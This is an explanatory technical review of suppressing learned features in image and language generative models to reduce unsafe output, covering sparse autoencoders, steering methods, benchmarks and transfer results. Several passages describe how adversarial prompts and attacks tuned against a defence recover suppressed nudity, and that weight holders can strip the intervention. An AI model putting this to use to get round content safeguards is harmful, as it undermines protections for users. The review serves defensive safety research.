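# Suppressing learned features in generative models: transfer across datasets, effects on harmless inputs, and conditional gating

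## What feature suppression is and how it is tested

Feature suppression is a way to make a generative model produce less unsafe content without retraining it or otherwise changing its stored parameters. Text-to-image models and language models compute intermediate results as they generate output, and each result is a long list of numbers. Some directions in those numbers correspond to recognisable concepts, such as nudity, blood or a style of painting. A developer who has located the direction for an unwanted concept can weaken it while the model runs, which should make the concept appear less often in the output.

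This design has two problems. Developers choose the directions and the strength of the intervention using one set of prompts, but users send different ones, so a reduction in unsafe output may not carry over. The same directions can also be involved in harmless requests, such as one for a picture of a medical emergency or a boxing match, so suppressing them can alter the output or make a language model refuse. Developers can try to limit that damage with a gate, a test that determines whether or how strongly to intervene on a given input.

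### How image and language models compute

Much of this research began on Stable Diffusion, an open model that uses latent diffusion. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method. An autoencoder first learns to compress images into a small grid of numbers, the latent, and to rebuild images from it. Generation begins with a latent of random noise. A second network, the denoiser, predicts the noise in that latent and removes some of it. This process repeats, often for tens of steps, and the autoencoder then turns the result into a picture. The prompt enters through a text encoder, which converts each token (a word or a fragment of one) into a vector.

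Stable Diffusion's denoiser is a U-Net, a network that passes the latent down through coarser grids and back up to full size. Its cross-attention layers connect the image to the prompt by giving each position on the image grid a mixture of the prompt tokens' vectors, weighted by how well each token matches that position. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that the U-Net has about 860 million parameters and the text encoder 123 million. The text encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors.

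At each step the denoiser usually runs twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) write this "classifier-free guidance" in *Safe Latent Diffusion* as

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t) + s\,[\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t)]$$

where $z_t$ is the current latent, $c$ the encoded prompt, $\epsilon$ the predicted noise and $s$ the guidance scale. Anyone who intervenes inside the denoiser has to decide which of the two runs to change. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, found that adding the same feature to both runs weakens its effect, so they add it to the run with the prompt and subtract it from the other.

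Many newer models replace the U-Net with a transformer that works on patches of the latent, as Peebles and Xie (2022) proposed in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*. FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer with 12 billion parameters, appears often in suppression research. *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) explains that it has two text encoders. CLIP supplies a single vector for the whole prompt, while T5, which comes from a language model, supplies one vector per token. According to *ReFlex* (2025), FLUX.1 has 19 double-stream layers, which use separate weights for text and image, followed by 38 single-stream layers, which use the same weights for both. It has no separate cross-attention module, so there is no obvious place to apply an intervention built for one. In *SHIFT*, Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026) therefore intervene at a new site, the text vectors as they leave the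 double-stream blocks.

A language model is also a transformer. It turns each input token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds it to them. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to compute a probability for each possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the input and repeats the process.

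An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer for one token, image patch or step. It may be the residual stream, a layer's update to it, or the values inside a layer. The Stable Diffusion blocks that Cywiński and Deja (2025) study in *SAeUron* produce a 16 by 16 grid of activations of 1,280 numbers each at every step, so one block yields 12,800 activations for one image over 50 steps.

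### Features and sparse autoencoders

A single number in an activation seldom has one clear meaning, because the same number takes part in many unrelated concepts. Directions serve better. Surkov and colleagues start from the observation that many activations are close to a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each such vector is a feature, and its coefficient gives the strength with which it is present. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns the dictionary. In its standard form, as Cywiński and Deja give it,

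$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

The encoder takes an activation $x$, subtracts a learned offset, multiplies by the matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and adds a second offset. ReLU then sets every negative value to zero. The result $z$ has one entry per feature, and typically several times as many entries as $x$. The decoder multiplies each entry of $z$ by that feature's direction, a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, and adds up the products to give $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$.

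Training has to reward accurate reconstruction and small numbers of active features at once. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, use the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

in which the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second, the sum of the absolute feature strengths, pushes most of them to zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance. Cywiński and Deja instead use an encoder called TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $z$. Their loss has no penalty on $z$, only an auxiliary term that keeps features from falling permanently silent. For scale, Surkov and colleagues trained each SAE on 384 million activations from 1.5 million prompts, and their best ones have 5,120 features, with 160 active at a time.

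SAE training uses no labels. Developers work out afterwards which features carry the unwanted concept, commonly by comparing feature strengths on prompts with and without it. Suppressing feature $i$, whose direction is $d_i$, then amounts to

$$x' = x - (1 - m)\,z_i\,d_i$$

A multiplier $m$ of 1 changes nothing, a value between 0 and 1 weakens the feature, 0 removes it, and a negative value reverses it. Subtracting from $x$, rather than replacing it with $\hat{x}$, preserves the part of $x$ that the SAE does not reconstruct.

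Konovalova and colleagues use simpler arithmetic to find a direction. They average the difference between activations on paired prompts, one with the concept and one without, and subtract that average from the model's activations. Activation steering is the broader term for changing activations at run time, including adding a direction to introduce a concept.

### Weight editing and filters

Weight editing removes a concept by changing the model's parameters. Some methods fine-tune the model not to generate the concept, while Unified Concept Editing (UCE) computes new attention weights from a formula. The edit is stored in the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets the edited version. But fine-tuning a model the size of FLUX.1 takes a lot of compute, and Cywiński and Deja argue that it often only masks the concept, which adversarial prompts can still bring back.

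Suppression is easier to adjust and inspect, but also easier to remove. Konovalova and colleagues state that their method leaves the concept in the weights, and they intend it for hosted services, where the operator controls the running code. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the intervention.

Filters check the prompt or the finished picture without changing the generator. Alibaba AAIG's *InGuard* (2026) lists the drawbacks: an image filter acts only after every denoising step has run, and a flagged request is refused even when a modified picture would have served the user. When someone else runs the code, filters are no more secure than suppression. Schramowski and colleagues found that the website lexica.art generated pictures that Stable Diffusion's own safety checker withholds.

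Several run-time methods don't use features from inside the denoiser. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), by Schramowski and colleagues, pushes the predicted noise away from a written description of unsafe content. SAFREE edits the text encoder's vectors before denoising starts. Both are common baselines in tests of suppression.

### Four kinds of transfer

Developers choose features and settings on a source dataset, then test the result on a target dataset. Transfer is the extent to which a reduction in unsafe output on the source persists on the target. Papers use "transfer" or "generalisation" for four different changes, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

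The mildest change is to new prompts in the same category of harm. Konovalova and colleagues derive their nudity direction from 135 pairs of prompts and test it on the same model with a public benchmark of real users' prompts. Even this transfer can fail if the direction reflects the wording of the source prompts more than the concept. In *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) estimated each unsafe category's directions in the text encoder from two separate samples of terms, and the two estimates were far apart when the samples were small.

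Transfer to a new category of harm is a stricter test, in which features chosen for violence or hate, for example, must also reduce sexual content. Xue and colleagues set up their main experiment this way, with six categories as the source and sexual content as the target. However, their method retrains the SAE's decoder on a few examples from the target, so the experiment measures quick adaptation and doesn't show what happens with a harm that the developers never anticipated.

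Adversarial prompts may belong to a familiar category, but they are worded to draw unsafe output from a model or to get past a safeguard. Most published tests use fixed lists of such prompts, prepared against other models or other defences. A low score on these lists shows resistance to an existing attack, but it is much weaker evidence of resistance to an attacker who can study the safeguard being tested. Park and colleagues concede that such adaptive attacks remain harder for their own method.

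Transferring suppression to a new backbone, meaning a different generative model, can involve reusing fitted values or only the procedure that produces them. Konovalova and colleagues take vectors computed on FLUX.1 schnell, a version distilled to run in four steps, and apply them unchanged to FLUX.1 dev. The SAEs of Surkov and colleagues, trained on SDXL Turbo, still reconstruct activations well in SDXL base. Both cases reuse fitted values, but between closely related models. Park and colleagues transfer their method to a wider range of models, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to four newer ones including FLUX.1, but they recompute their reference phrases with each model's own text encoder, so only the procedure transfers. That is probably the most one can hope for with an unrelated architecture, since a direction from a U-Net has no defined meaning in a transformer with different layers.

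### The test sets

Most image studies use I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts). Schramowski and colleagues built it by searching lexica.art with 26 keywords and keeping the prompts behind the pictures it returned. Only 1.5% of the prompts count as toxic text, yet Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced inappropriate pictures 39% of the time. I2P therefore tests whether a safeguard catches harm that isn't obvious from the wording of the prompt. The sizes of the adversarial sets below come from *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024).

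| Test set | Contents | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| I2P | 4,703 user prompts: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images, illegal activity | Unsafe pictures from mostly ordinary wording |
| Ring-A-Bell | Adversarial prompts: 95 in each nudity set, 750 for violence | Resistance to adversarial wording in two categories |
| MMA-Diffusion | 1,000 adversarial prompts | Resistance to strong attacks made without access to the model's internals |
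| UnlearnDiffAtk | 142 adversarial prompts | Whether a removed concept can be recovered |
| COCO | Captions of everyday photographs | Picture quality and fidelity to harmless prompts |
| Sorry-Bench | Unsafe instructions to a language model, sorted by topic | Whether the model complies or refuses |
| WildGuard | Harmful and harmless prompts with labels, some adversarial | Compliance with harm, and refusal of harmless requests |
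| Alpaca | Ordinary instructions to a language model | Whether normal use survives |

COCO is the standard harmless set. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) uses its 2017 validation set, and Park and colleagues generate 10,000 images from COCO. Its captions describe ordinary scenes, so COCO can reveal general damage to a model, but it contains few safety-adjacent prompts, which are harmless requests close in meaning to unsafe ones.

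Some adversarial prompt sets work better than others on newer models. Park and colleagues measured a 96.2% success rate for MMA-Diffusion on unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4. On five newer models, *InGuard* reports pornographic output for between 1.24% and 25.53% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts, compared with 44.83% to 60.34% for Ring-A-Bell. The two papers use different judges, which may explain part of the difference between their MMA-Diffusion results. If an unprotected model produces pornographic output for only 1.24% of prompts, a rate of 1% with a safeguard is almost no evidence that the safeguard works, so every result needs to be reported with the unprotected rate.

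### Judges and metrics

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of unsafe prompts that still yield output judged unsafe, and lower is better. Image studies often generate several pictures per prompt, which allows two ways of counting. With $N$ prompts, $K$ pictures for each, and $b_{i,k}$ equal to 1 when picture $k$ for prompt $i$ is unsafe and 0 otherwise, Xue and colleagues define

$$R_{\mathrm{image}} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} b_{i,k}, \qquad R_{\mathrm{prompt}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_k b_{i,k}$$

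The image-level rate is the share of all pictures that are unsafe. The prompt-level rate is the share of prompts with at least one unsafe picture, so it cannot fall as $K$, the number of pictures per prompt, grows. For unprotected FLUX.1 dev on I2P, with ten pictures per prompt, the image-level rate is 24.74% and the prompt-level rate is 53.97%. If every prompt carried an equal risk, the prompt-level rate would be about 94%, so the unsafe pictures evidently cluster on certain prompts.

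Researchers use automatic classifiers to decide whether generated images are unsafe. NudeNet detects exposed body parts, and its results depend on which parts researchers count and what confidence threshold they set. Schramowski and colleagues count only genitalia, while Konovalova and colleagues count nude body parts detected with a confidence above 0.6. Q16, which is trained on people's moral ratings of images, covers a wider range of harm and tends to flag too many images. Many studies call an image unsafe if either classifier flags it. Schramowski and colleagues estimate that the false-positive rate of this combination is roughly equal to the overall rate of unsafe images they measured under SLD's strongest setting, 9%. A measured rate near 9% may therefore mean that little unsafe content is left.

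Vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture, are a newer kind of judge. Park and colleagues ask one, Qwen3-VL, whether each category of harm is present, even if only implied. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) also gives the judge a description of the particular risky element to look for. ShieldGemma, a family of safety classifiers from Google, is also used to judge unsafe content. For language models, a judge must distinguish compliance from refusal, and refusing a harmless request counts as over-refusal.

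Two scores track damage to image quality. The CLIP score, in the definition of *PromptGuard* (2025), is the average cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for the prompt and its vector for the picture; higher means a closer match. (Schramowski and colleagues report a CLIP distance, for which lower is better.) The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated pictures with a reference set, using vectors from the image classifier Inception:

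$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of those vectors for the reference ($r$) and generated ($g$) pictures, and a lower FID is better. FID describes the whole collection, so it can stay about the same even when suppression visibly changes individual harmless pictures. The CLIP score can also stay about the same if each altered picture still fits its caption.

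## Choosing the features and suppressing them

A developer who suppresses a concept with a sparse autoencoder has to choose a layer, a set of training activations, the features to treat as the concept, and a multiplier. Cywiński and Deja's method, SAeUron, is a convenient example because they published their settings for every object and style they removed. Their final version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, replaced some results from their January preprint, so older summaries may quote different numbers.

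### The layer and the SAE

Choosing features starts with choosing a layer, because an SAE learns its dictionary from one layer's activations. Cywiński and Deja disabled the cross-attention blocks in Stable Diffusion's U-Net one at a time, letting the input pass through unchanged, to find which block's absence most damaged styles and which most damaged objects. The artistic style almost vanished without block up.1.2, so they suppress styles there. The evidence for the object block, up.1.1, was weaker because objects remained visible without it, though they were more degraded than when any other block was disabled.

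Next they generated pictures and stored the activations. They used 80 simple prompts for each of 20 objects and appended the names of 50 styles, so that the training data covered everything they might later remove. They recorded all 50 denoising steps but kept only the activations from the run with the prompt, although the SAE processes the runs both with and without the prompt during generation.

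Each SAE has 20,480 features, 16 times the length of an activation, and uses about 32 of them at a time. Training took 28 hours for the object block and 59 hours for the style block on a single workstation GPU. A developer can skip training if someone has already published an SAE for the same layer of the same model. The two SAEs leave 18% and 20% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and SAeUron adds this reconstruction error back after decoding.

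### Scoring the features

To find the features for a concept $c$, Cywiński and Deja collect activations from pictures that contain it, $D_c$, and from pictures that do not, $D_{\neg c}$. Feature $i$ at denoising step $t$ then gets the score

$$\mathrm{score}(i,t,c) = \frac{\mu(i,t,D_c)}{\sum_j \mu(j,t,D_c) + \delta} - \frac{\mu(i,t,D_{\neg c})}{\sum_j \mu(j,t,D_{\neg c}) + \delta}$$

where $\mu(i,t,D)$ is the feature's mean strength over the activations in $D$, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each fraction is the feature's share of all feature strength in that set. Suppose a feature averages 2.0 on pictures of dogs and 0.42 on other pictures, and the means of all features add up to 40 in both sets. Its score is 0.05 minus 0.0105, or about 0.04. A feature that is equally strong everywhere scores zero, however strong it is.

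Nearly all scores in their data were close to zero, so only a few features were specific to each concept. They discarded features that never activated and those that activated more often than 99% of the others, then selected a fixed number of the highest-scoring features. One feature per style was enough. For objects, they tuned the number on validation data, and it ranged from 1 for cats and 2 for dogs to 30 for trees and waterfalls. Each denoising step has its own scores, so the selected features can change as the picture forms.

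A high score shows that a feature accompanies a concept, but it doesn't show that the feature produces it. Cywiński and Deja first tested whether a simple classifier could name the object in a picture from 40 selected features, two per object. It could at most steps, but 40 random features also did far better than guessing. Information about objects is evidently spread over many features, so classification accuracy is weak evidence that the selected ones are special. A second test was more direct. They strengthened a style's feature while generating from an empty prompt, and the pictures took on that style. (The same operation can amplify a refusal feature in a language model.)

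### The suppression rule

SAeUron changes the strength $z_i$ of each selected feature as follows:

$$z_i' = \begin{cases} \gamma_c\,\mu(i,t,D_c)\,z_i & \text{if } z_i > \mu(i,t,D) \\ z_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $D$ is the whole validation set, including examples with and without the concept, and $\gamma_c$ is a negative number that the developer sets. The rule applies separately to every patch of the image grid at every step.

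In the dog example, the feature's mean on the concept is 2.0. If dogs make up a twentieth of the validation set, its general mean is about 0.5. With $\gamma_c = -1$, the rule multiplies the feature's strength by −2 wherever it exceeds 0.5. A patch with a strength of 1.5 ends up at −3.0, so its activation loses 4.5 times the feature's direction. A harmless patch at 0.6 also exceeds the general mean, so it ends up at −1.2 and its activation loses 1.8 times the direction. A harmless patch at 0.4 is unchanged.

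The comparison with the general mean is already a crude threshold for each feature. Cywiński and Deja included it so that the method would leave weak, incidental activity alone. But the threshold is abrupt, leaving a strength of 0.50 unchanged while turning 0.51 into −1.02. It is also low in practice, because an SAE feature is zero on most patches and those zeros pull the mean down. A feature that is active on 2% of patches, always with a strength of 10, has a general mean of only 0.2. Almost any real occurrence of it will exceed the threshold, whether or not the picture is harmful.

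The rule also makes $\gamma_c$ hard to interpret. Cywiński and Deja describe the multiplier as normalised by the feature's mean on the concept, but the printed formula multiplies by that mean. With $\gamma_c = -1$, a feature whose mean is 0.1 nearly disappears, while one whose mean is 5 is reversed and becomes five times as strong. This may partly explain why −1 worked for every style, while objects needed values from −5 for frogs to −30 for bears, rabbits and several others. Cywiński and Deja found similar results over a broad range of settings, but they show this only for cats, dogs and towers. Reimplementations should record the product $\gamma_c\,\mu(i,t,D_c)$, since that is the multiplier applied to the feature.

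The decoder then converts the modified strengths back into an activation. SAeUron adds the reconstruction error and passes the result to the next block of the U-Net. The whole procedure adds 1.92% to the generation time.

### Results on styles and objects

The main test of SAeUron uses UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 50 artistic styles and 20 everyday objects, none of which are unsafe content. The benchmark includes a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned to draw these styles and objects, and classifiers trained to recognise them. A good result means that a method can remove "cartoon style" or "dogs" without affecting the rest. This is useful evidence of precision, but little evidence of how well the method would remove nudity or violence.

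The "removed" columns below give the share of pictures generated from prompts naming the concept in which the classifier no longer recognises it. The "kept" columns give the classifier's accuracy on everything else. The three rival methods, UCE, ESD and SalUn, all edit the model's weights. ESD fine-tunes the model away from the concept, and SalUn fine-tunes only the parameters most sensitive to it.

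| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 95.80% | 99.10% | 99.40% | 78.82% | 95.47% | 95.58% |
| SalUn | 86.26% | 90.39% | 95.08% | 86.91% | 96.35% | 99.59% |
| ESD | 98.58% | 80.97% | 93.96% | 92.15% | 55.78% | 44.23% |
| UCE | 98.40% | 60.22% | 47.71% | 94.31% | 39.35% | 34.67% |

For styles, SAeUron scores about three points lower than ESD on removal but preserves far more of the other styles. When it suppressed 49 of the 50 styles together, removal was 99.29% and the remaining style was preserved in 96.67% of cases. But these SAEs had seen every style in training, and removal was much less reliable for styles that an SAE had not seen.

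Objects are harder to suppress, partly because similar objects share features. SalUn beats SAeUron on all three object measures, so the common claim that suppression is more precise than weight editing doesn't hold here. When Cywiński and Deja removed dogs, generated pictures of cats got worse too. They traced the damage to a single feature, involved in drawing heads, that their scoring had selected for both animals during the first ten steps. They could find the cause by looking at the feature, but tracing such damage in a fine-tuned model would be difficult.

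The removal figures for objects may also be too high or too low. A ruined picture counts as a successful removal if the classifier fails to recognise the object. A successful removal can count as a failure, because the classifier must name one of the 20 objects even when suppression has left none. Cywiński and Deja encountered this second error when they attacked their own object removal with adversarial prompts. By the classifier's labels, the attack often succeeded, but the object was still missing from the example pictures they inspected, and the average CLIP similarity between picture and object name rose only from 0.233 to 0.240.

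### Results on nudity and other harms

For unsafe content, Cywiński and Deja trained another SAE on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 30,000 COCO captions plus the prompts "naked man" and "naked woman". They selected features that were strongly active on those two prompts and inactive on a sample of the captions. Then they generated pictures from the I2P prompts and used NudeNet to count exposed body parts.

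SAeUron reduced NudeNet detections from 743 on the unprotected model to 18, the lowest total in the paper's comparison. The features came from two short phrases and the test prompts from real users, so the suppression transferred to new prompts within one category. Image quality on COCO hardly changed, with the CLIP score going from 31.34 to 30.89 and FID from 14.04 to 14.37. NudeNet's total includes armpits, bellies and feet, and the ranking changes if only buttocks, breasts and genitalia count. SAeUron then has 8 detections, while AdvUn, a weight-editing method trained against adversarial prompts, has 2. AdvUn's lower count comes with a lower CLIP score of 28.14.

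SAeUron also resisted UnlearnDiffAtk when the attack tuned each prompt to defeat the safeguard. None of the 143 original prompts produced nudity, and 1.4% did after tuning. SAFREE's rate rose from 26.06% to 85.59%, which shows that testing only a fixed list of prompts can greatly underestimate how often a safeguard fails under attack.

The method had almost no effect outside nudity. Across six other I2P categories, the Q16 classifier flagged 44.6% of images with SAeUron and 46.9% without it. The rates for self-harm, shocking images and illegal activity fell by a few points, while those for hate, harassment and violence rose slightly. Safe Latent Diffusion reduced the overall rate to 28.2% on the same test. The authors explain that their features correspond to visible parts such as ears and whiskers. Nudity is made of such parts, but harassment has no fixed appearance, so there may be no small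 set of features to suppress. Q16 tends to flag too many images, which could hide some improvement, but this cannot explain why other methods did so much better with the same classifier.

### Suppressing features of the text

Abstract harms may be easier to describe in words than to locate in patches of an image. Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, train their SAE on the text encoder. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 they use the tenth of its twelve layers and an SAE with 3,072 features. There is no scoring step. The developer writes a phrase for the unwanted concept, in this case a list of words for nakedness and body parts, and the SAE encodes it. The method then changes the activations $x$ of every prompt to

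$$x' = x + W_{\mathrm{dec}}\big(\lambda\,\mathrm{Enc}(x_C)\big)$$

where $x_C$ holds the activations for the concept phrase, and a negative $\lambda$ removes the concept.

This method is convenient because suppressing a new concept requires only a new phrase. The subtraction happens once per prompt instead of at every denoising step, and a developer can reuse the SAE in any image model that has the same text encoder. But the amount subtracted depends only on the phrase and $\lambda$, so a prompt about a bowl of fruit is shifted as far as one about a naked person. SAeUron, by contrast, does nothing where its features are inactive. The method also subtracts every feature that the phrase activates, including any that ordinary descriptions of people share.

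Kim and Ghadiyaram report that the attack success rate on I2P fell from 17.8% to 0.36%, but they had trained the SAE on the I2P prompts, so this result gives little evidence about transfer. The adversarial sets are a better test. The average rate over four of them fell from 87.05% to 4.28%, the lowest among methods that leave the weights alone, although MACE, a fine-tuning method, reached 1.68%. These attacks were fixed lists, so the result is not comparable with SAeUron's 1.4% under an attack tuned against it. On COCO, FID worsened from 16.71 to 18.67 and CLIP score from 31.3 to 30.8.

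Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, also work in the text encoder but are more selective about features. They chose the text encoder mainly because the text embedding largely determines what the picture shows, and because the U-Net runs dozens of times for each picture, so a small change inside it can have unexpected effects.

Interpret then Deactivate addresses the problem that concepts can share features. For example, "nudity" and "person" both involve the human body. For each concept, the method records every feature's highest strength on any of the concept's tokens and lists the strongest features. It does the same for a set of harmless concepts, called the retain set, and deletes any feature on their lists from the list for the concept being removed. It then scales down the remaining features. To remove several concepts,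 the developer combines their lists without training anything new.

The deletion step addresses the kind of overlap that damaged SAeUron's images of cats, but it depends on the choice of retain set. A short set misses features that harmless prompts need, while a very broad one could leave too few features to suppress the target. SAeUron's score is less strict, since a feature with some harmless use can still rank highly if it is much stronger on the target.

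Interpret then Deactivate replaces each activation with the SAE's reconstruction without adding back the reconstruction error, so even a prompt with no suppressed features would be slightly altered. Tian and colleagues therefore add a gate based on the size of that error. If the error is small, the method treats the activation as containing a target concept and uses the modified version; otherwise, it keeps the original. In their test, the errors for 50 target celebrities were clearly separate from those for 100 other celebrities, 100 artistic styles and 30,000 COCO captions.

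This kind of gate works only if the SAE reconstructs the target better than ordinary text. A better general-purpose SAE would make the gate worse, because harmless prompts would then have small reconstruction errors too. Celebrities are also a favourable case, since a prompt normally has to name the person. Most I2P prompts contain no explicit wording, so a gate on the text could miss them. Kim and Ghadiyaram's constant shift can affect such prompts without having to detect them.

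### Training one feature per concept

All of these methods search for a concept's features after the SAE has been trained. By then, one concept may be split across many features. SAeUron, for example, needs 30 features for trees. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) uses labels during training to concentrate each concept in a single feature.

They first train an ordinary SAE and use SAeUron's score to assign each concept to its best feature. In a second phase they add a loss for the concepts $\mathcal{T}$ that are present in a training example:

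$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CA}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{T}} -\log \sigma(v_{i_c})$$

Here $v_{i_c}$ is the assigned feature's value before the SAE selects its largest entries, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the assigned feature responds strongly to its concept. Another term penalises correlation between features from different groups, such as objects and styles, and an L1 penalty discourages activity in general. The labels come from the prompts that generated the training pictures, so nobody has to annotate them. Suppression then follows SAeUron's rule with one feature.

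The clearest benefit of using a single feature is simpler tuning, because the developer only has to choose the multiplier. Cassano and colleagues report that this reduces the search for settings by 96.67%. They also report a 9.22% improvement over SAeUron on UnlearnCanvas objects, and a 28.4% improvement in removal accuracy when nine objects are removed one after another. But their average across styles and objects is 94.85%, less than one percentage point above the 94.03% that Cywiński and Deja report for SAeUron.

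The training losses may not separate similar concepts. The correlation penalty applies only between groups, and cats and dogs are both in the object group, so only the general pressure towards few active features separates their features. Supervision also requires a list of concepts before training starts. That is easy for 20 objects, but unsafe content has no such list, and a prompt that leads to a disturbing picture often doesn't name what is disturbing about it. Labels taken from the prompt would be missing for many of the examples that matter most.

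## Testing suppression on other datasets in image models

Researchers have tested transfer in image models with two kinds of direction. Two papers, one by Cywiński and Deja and one by Xue and colleagues, suppress features from an SAE's dictionary. *AEGIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) use dense directions, which are vectors taken from a model's activations without a dictionary. Dense directions have better results in these four papers, but that is only weak evidence about whether SAE features transfer.

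### New prompts in a known category

When Cywiński and Deja tested SAeUron on I2P, it removed nearly all NudeNet detections. Huang and colleagues later ran SAeUron's public code with its default settings. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it reduced the share of I2P pictures that showed nudity from 45% to 11%. The features transferred to other people's prompts, but less completely than the original detection count suggests.

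Transfer was much weaker on visual synonyms, which are harmless descriptions of things that look like unsafe content, such as spilled red paint for blood. SAeUron lowered the nudity rate on these prompts only from 98% to 70%. This is disappointing because SAeUron acts on activations inside the image network, where harmless wording should matter less. However, Huang and colleagues may not have run the same configuration as Cywiński and Deja. Huang and colleagues needed 11.60 seconds per picture with SAeUron and 3.11 seconds without it, whereas Cywiński and Deja reported a slowdown of 10% in the January 2025 version of their paper and 1.92% in the final one.

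Huang and colleagues built their own method, AEGIS, around visual synonyms. It works on attention heads, the parallel units whose outputs add up to the output of an attention layer. For each training prompt, they measure how closely each head's output resembles its output for an anchor prompt that names the unwanted concept, such as "A photo of a nude person". They then fit a logistic regression that predicts from these similarities whether the prompt is unsafe, using a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. For violence, about 10% of the heads account for nearly 70% of the total importance. The regression needs only 120 training prompts per concept.

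During generation, AEGIS changes the output $v$ of each selected head to

$$v' = v - \alpha\,\omega\,\lVert v \rVert\,\hat{a}, \qquad \omega = \min\!\left(1, \max\!\left(0, \frac{\cos(v,a)}{\beta}\right)\right)$$

where $a$ is the head's output for the anchor, $\hat{a}$ is the same vector scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The factor $\omega$ acts as a gate. It is zero when the output points away from the anchor, and it reaches 1 once their cosine similarity is at least $\beta$.

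The table gives the share of Stable Diffusion 1.4 pictures that show nudity, and the last column gives the CLIP score on harmless COCO captions. AdvUn is the weight-editing method trained against adversarial prompts.

| Method | I2P | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | Visual synonyms | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 45% | 73% | 94% | 98% | 30.85 |
| SAeUron | 11% | 58% | 64% | 70% | 29.32 |
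| AdvUn | 3% | 8% | 1% | 17% | 28.80 |
| AEGIS | 2% | 1% | 9% | 3% | 30.21 |

The I2P column is the fairest test of transfer, because Huang and colleagues located the heads with visual synonyms and never fitted AEGIS to I2P. The violence rate on I2P fell from 13% to 1%, but this result is less informative because the rate without AEGIS was already low. AEGIS had an advantage on visual synonyms because the rival methods had not been exposed to such prompts. When Huang and colleagues retrained ESD with the same data, its nudity rate on visual synonyms fell from 79.78% to zero, and its CLIP score dropped by about one point.

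A low unsafe rate can be misleading. In a control, steering randomly chosen heads cut nudity to between 0% and 1% on every test set, but it ruined the pictures, raising FID to 260, compared with 69 for the heads that the regression had selected. AEGIS had the highest CLIP score of the methods tested on harmless lookalikes, such as chopped tomatoes and mannequins.

### A new category of harm

In May 2026, Xue and colleagues published the most detailed test across categories. Their method, SafeDIG, learns features from six I2P categories and then adapts to the seventh, sexual content.

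The method pairs each harmful prompt in the source categories with a safe version that keeps the subject, scene and style. The SAE trains on the differences between the model's activations on the two prompts, safe minus harmful. For the target category, the encoder stays frozen, which preserves what each feature responds to, and only the decoder is retrained, which changes the direction each feature adds to the activation. The reasoning is that sexual and violent content may share features but express them along somewhat different directions. Retraining uses 64 or 256 target examples, depending on the layer, and draws a fifth of its training samples from the source categories to limit forgetting.

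SafeDIG has two ways of applying the result to an activation $a$:

$$\text{Blend:}\quad a' = (1-\beta)\,a + \beta\,\hat{a} \qquad\qquad \text{Repel:}\quad a' = a - \gamma\,(\hat{a}_{\mathrm{harm}} - a)$$

Here $\hat{a}$ is the SAE's full reconstruction, $\hat{a}_{\mathrm{harm}}$ is a reconstruction from the harmful features alone, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strengths. Blend moves the activation part of the way towards $\hat{a}$ (a fifth by default on FLUX.1), and Repel moves it away from $\hat{a}_{\mathrm{harm}}$.

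Both formulas differ from ordinary suppression. Repel can be rewritten as $(1+\gamma)\,a - \gamma\,\hat{a}_{\mathrm{harm}}$, so it enlarges the whole activation as well as subtracting the harmful part. An activation with no harmful features still grows by a factor of about $1+\gamma$, unless it reaches the cap that Xue and colleagues place on the size of the change. The encoder was also trained on differences between paired activations but receives single activations during generation, and Xue and colleagues did not test whether the features keep their meaning on these inputs.

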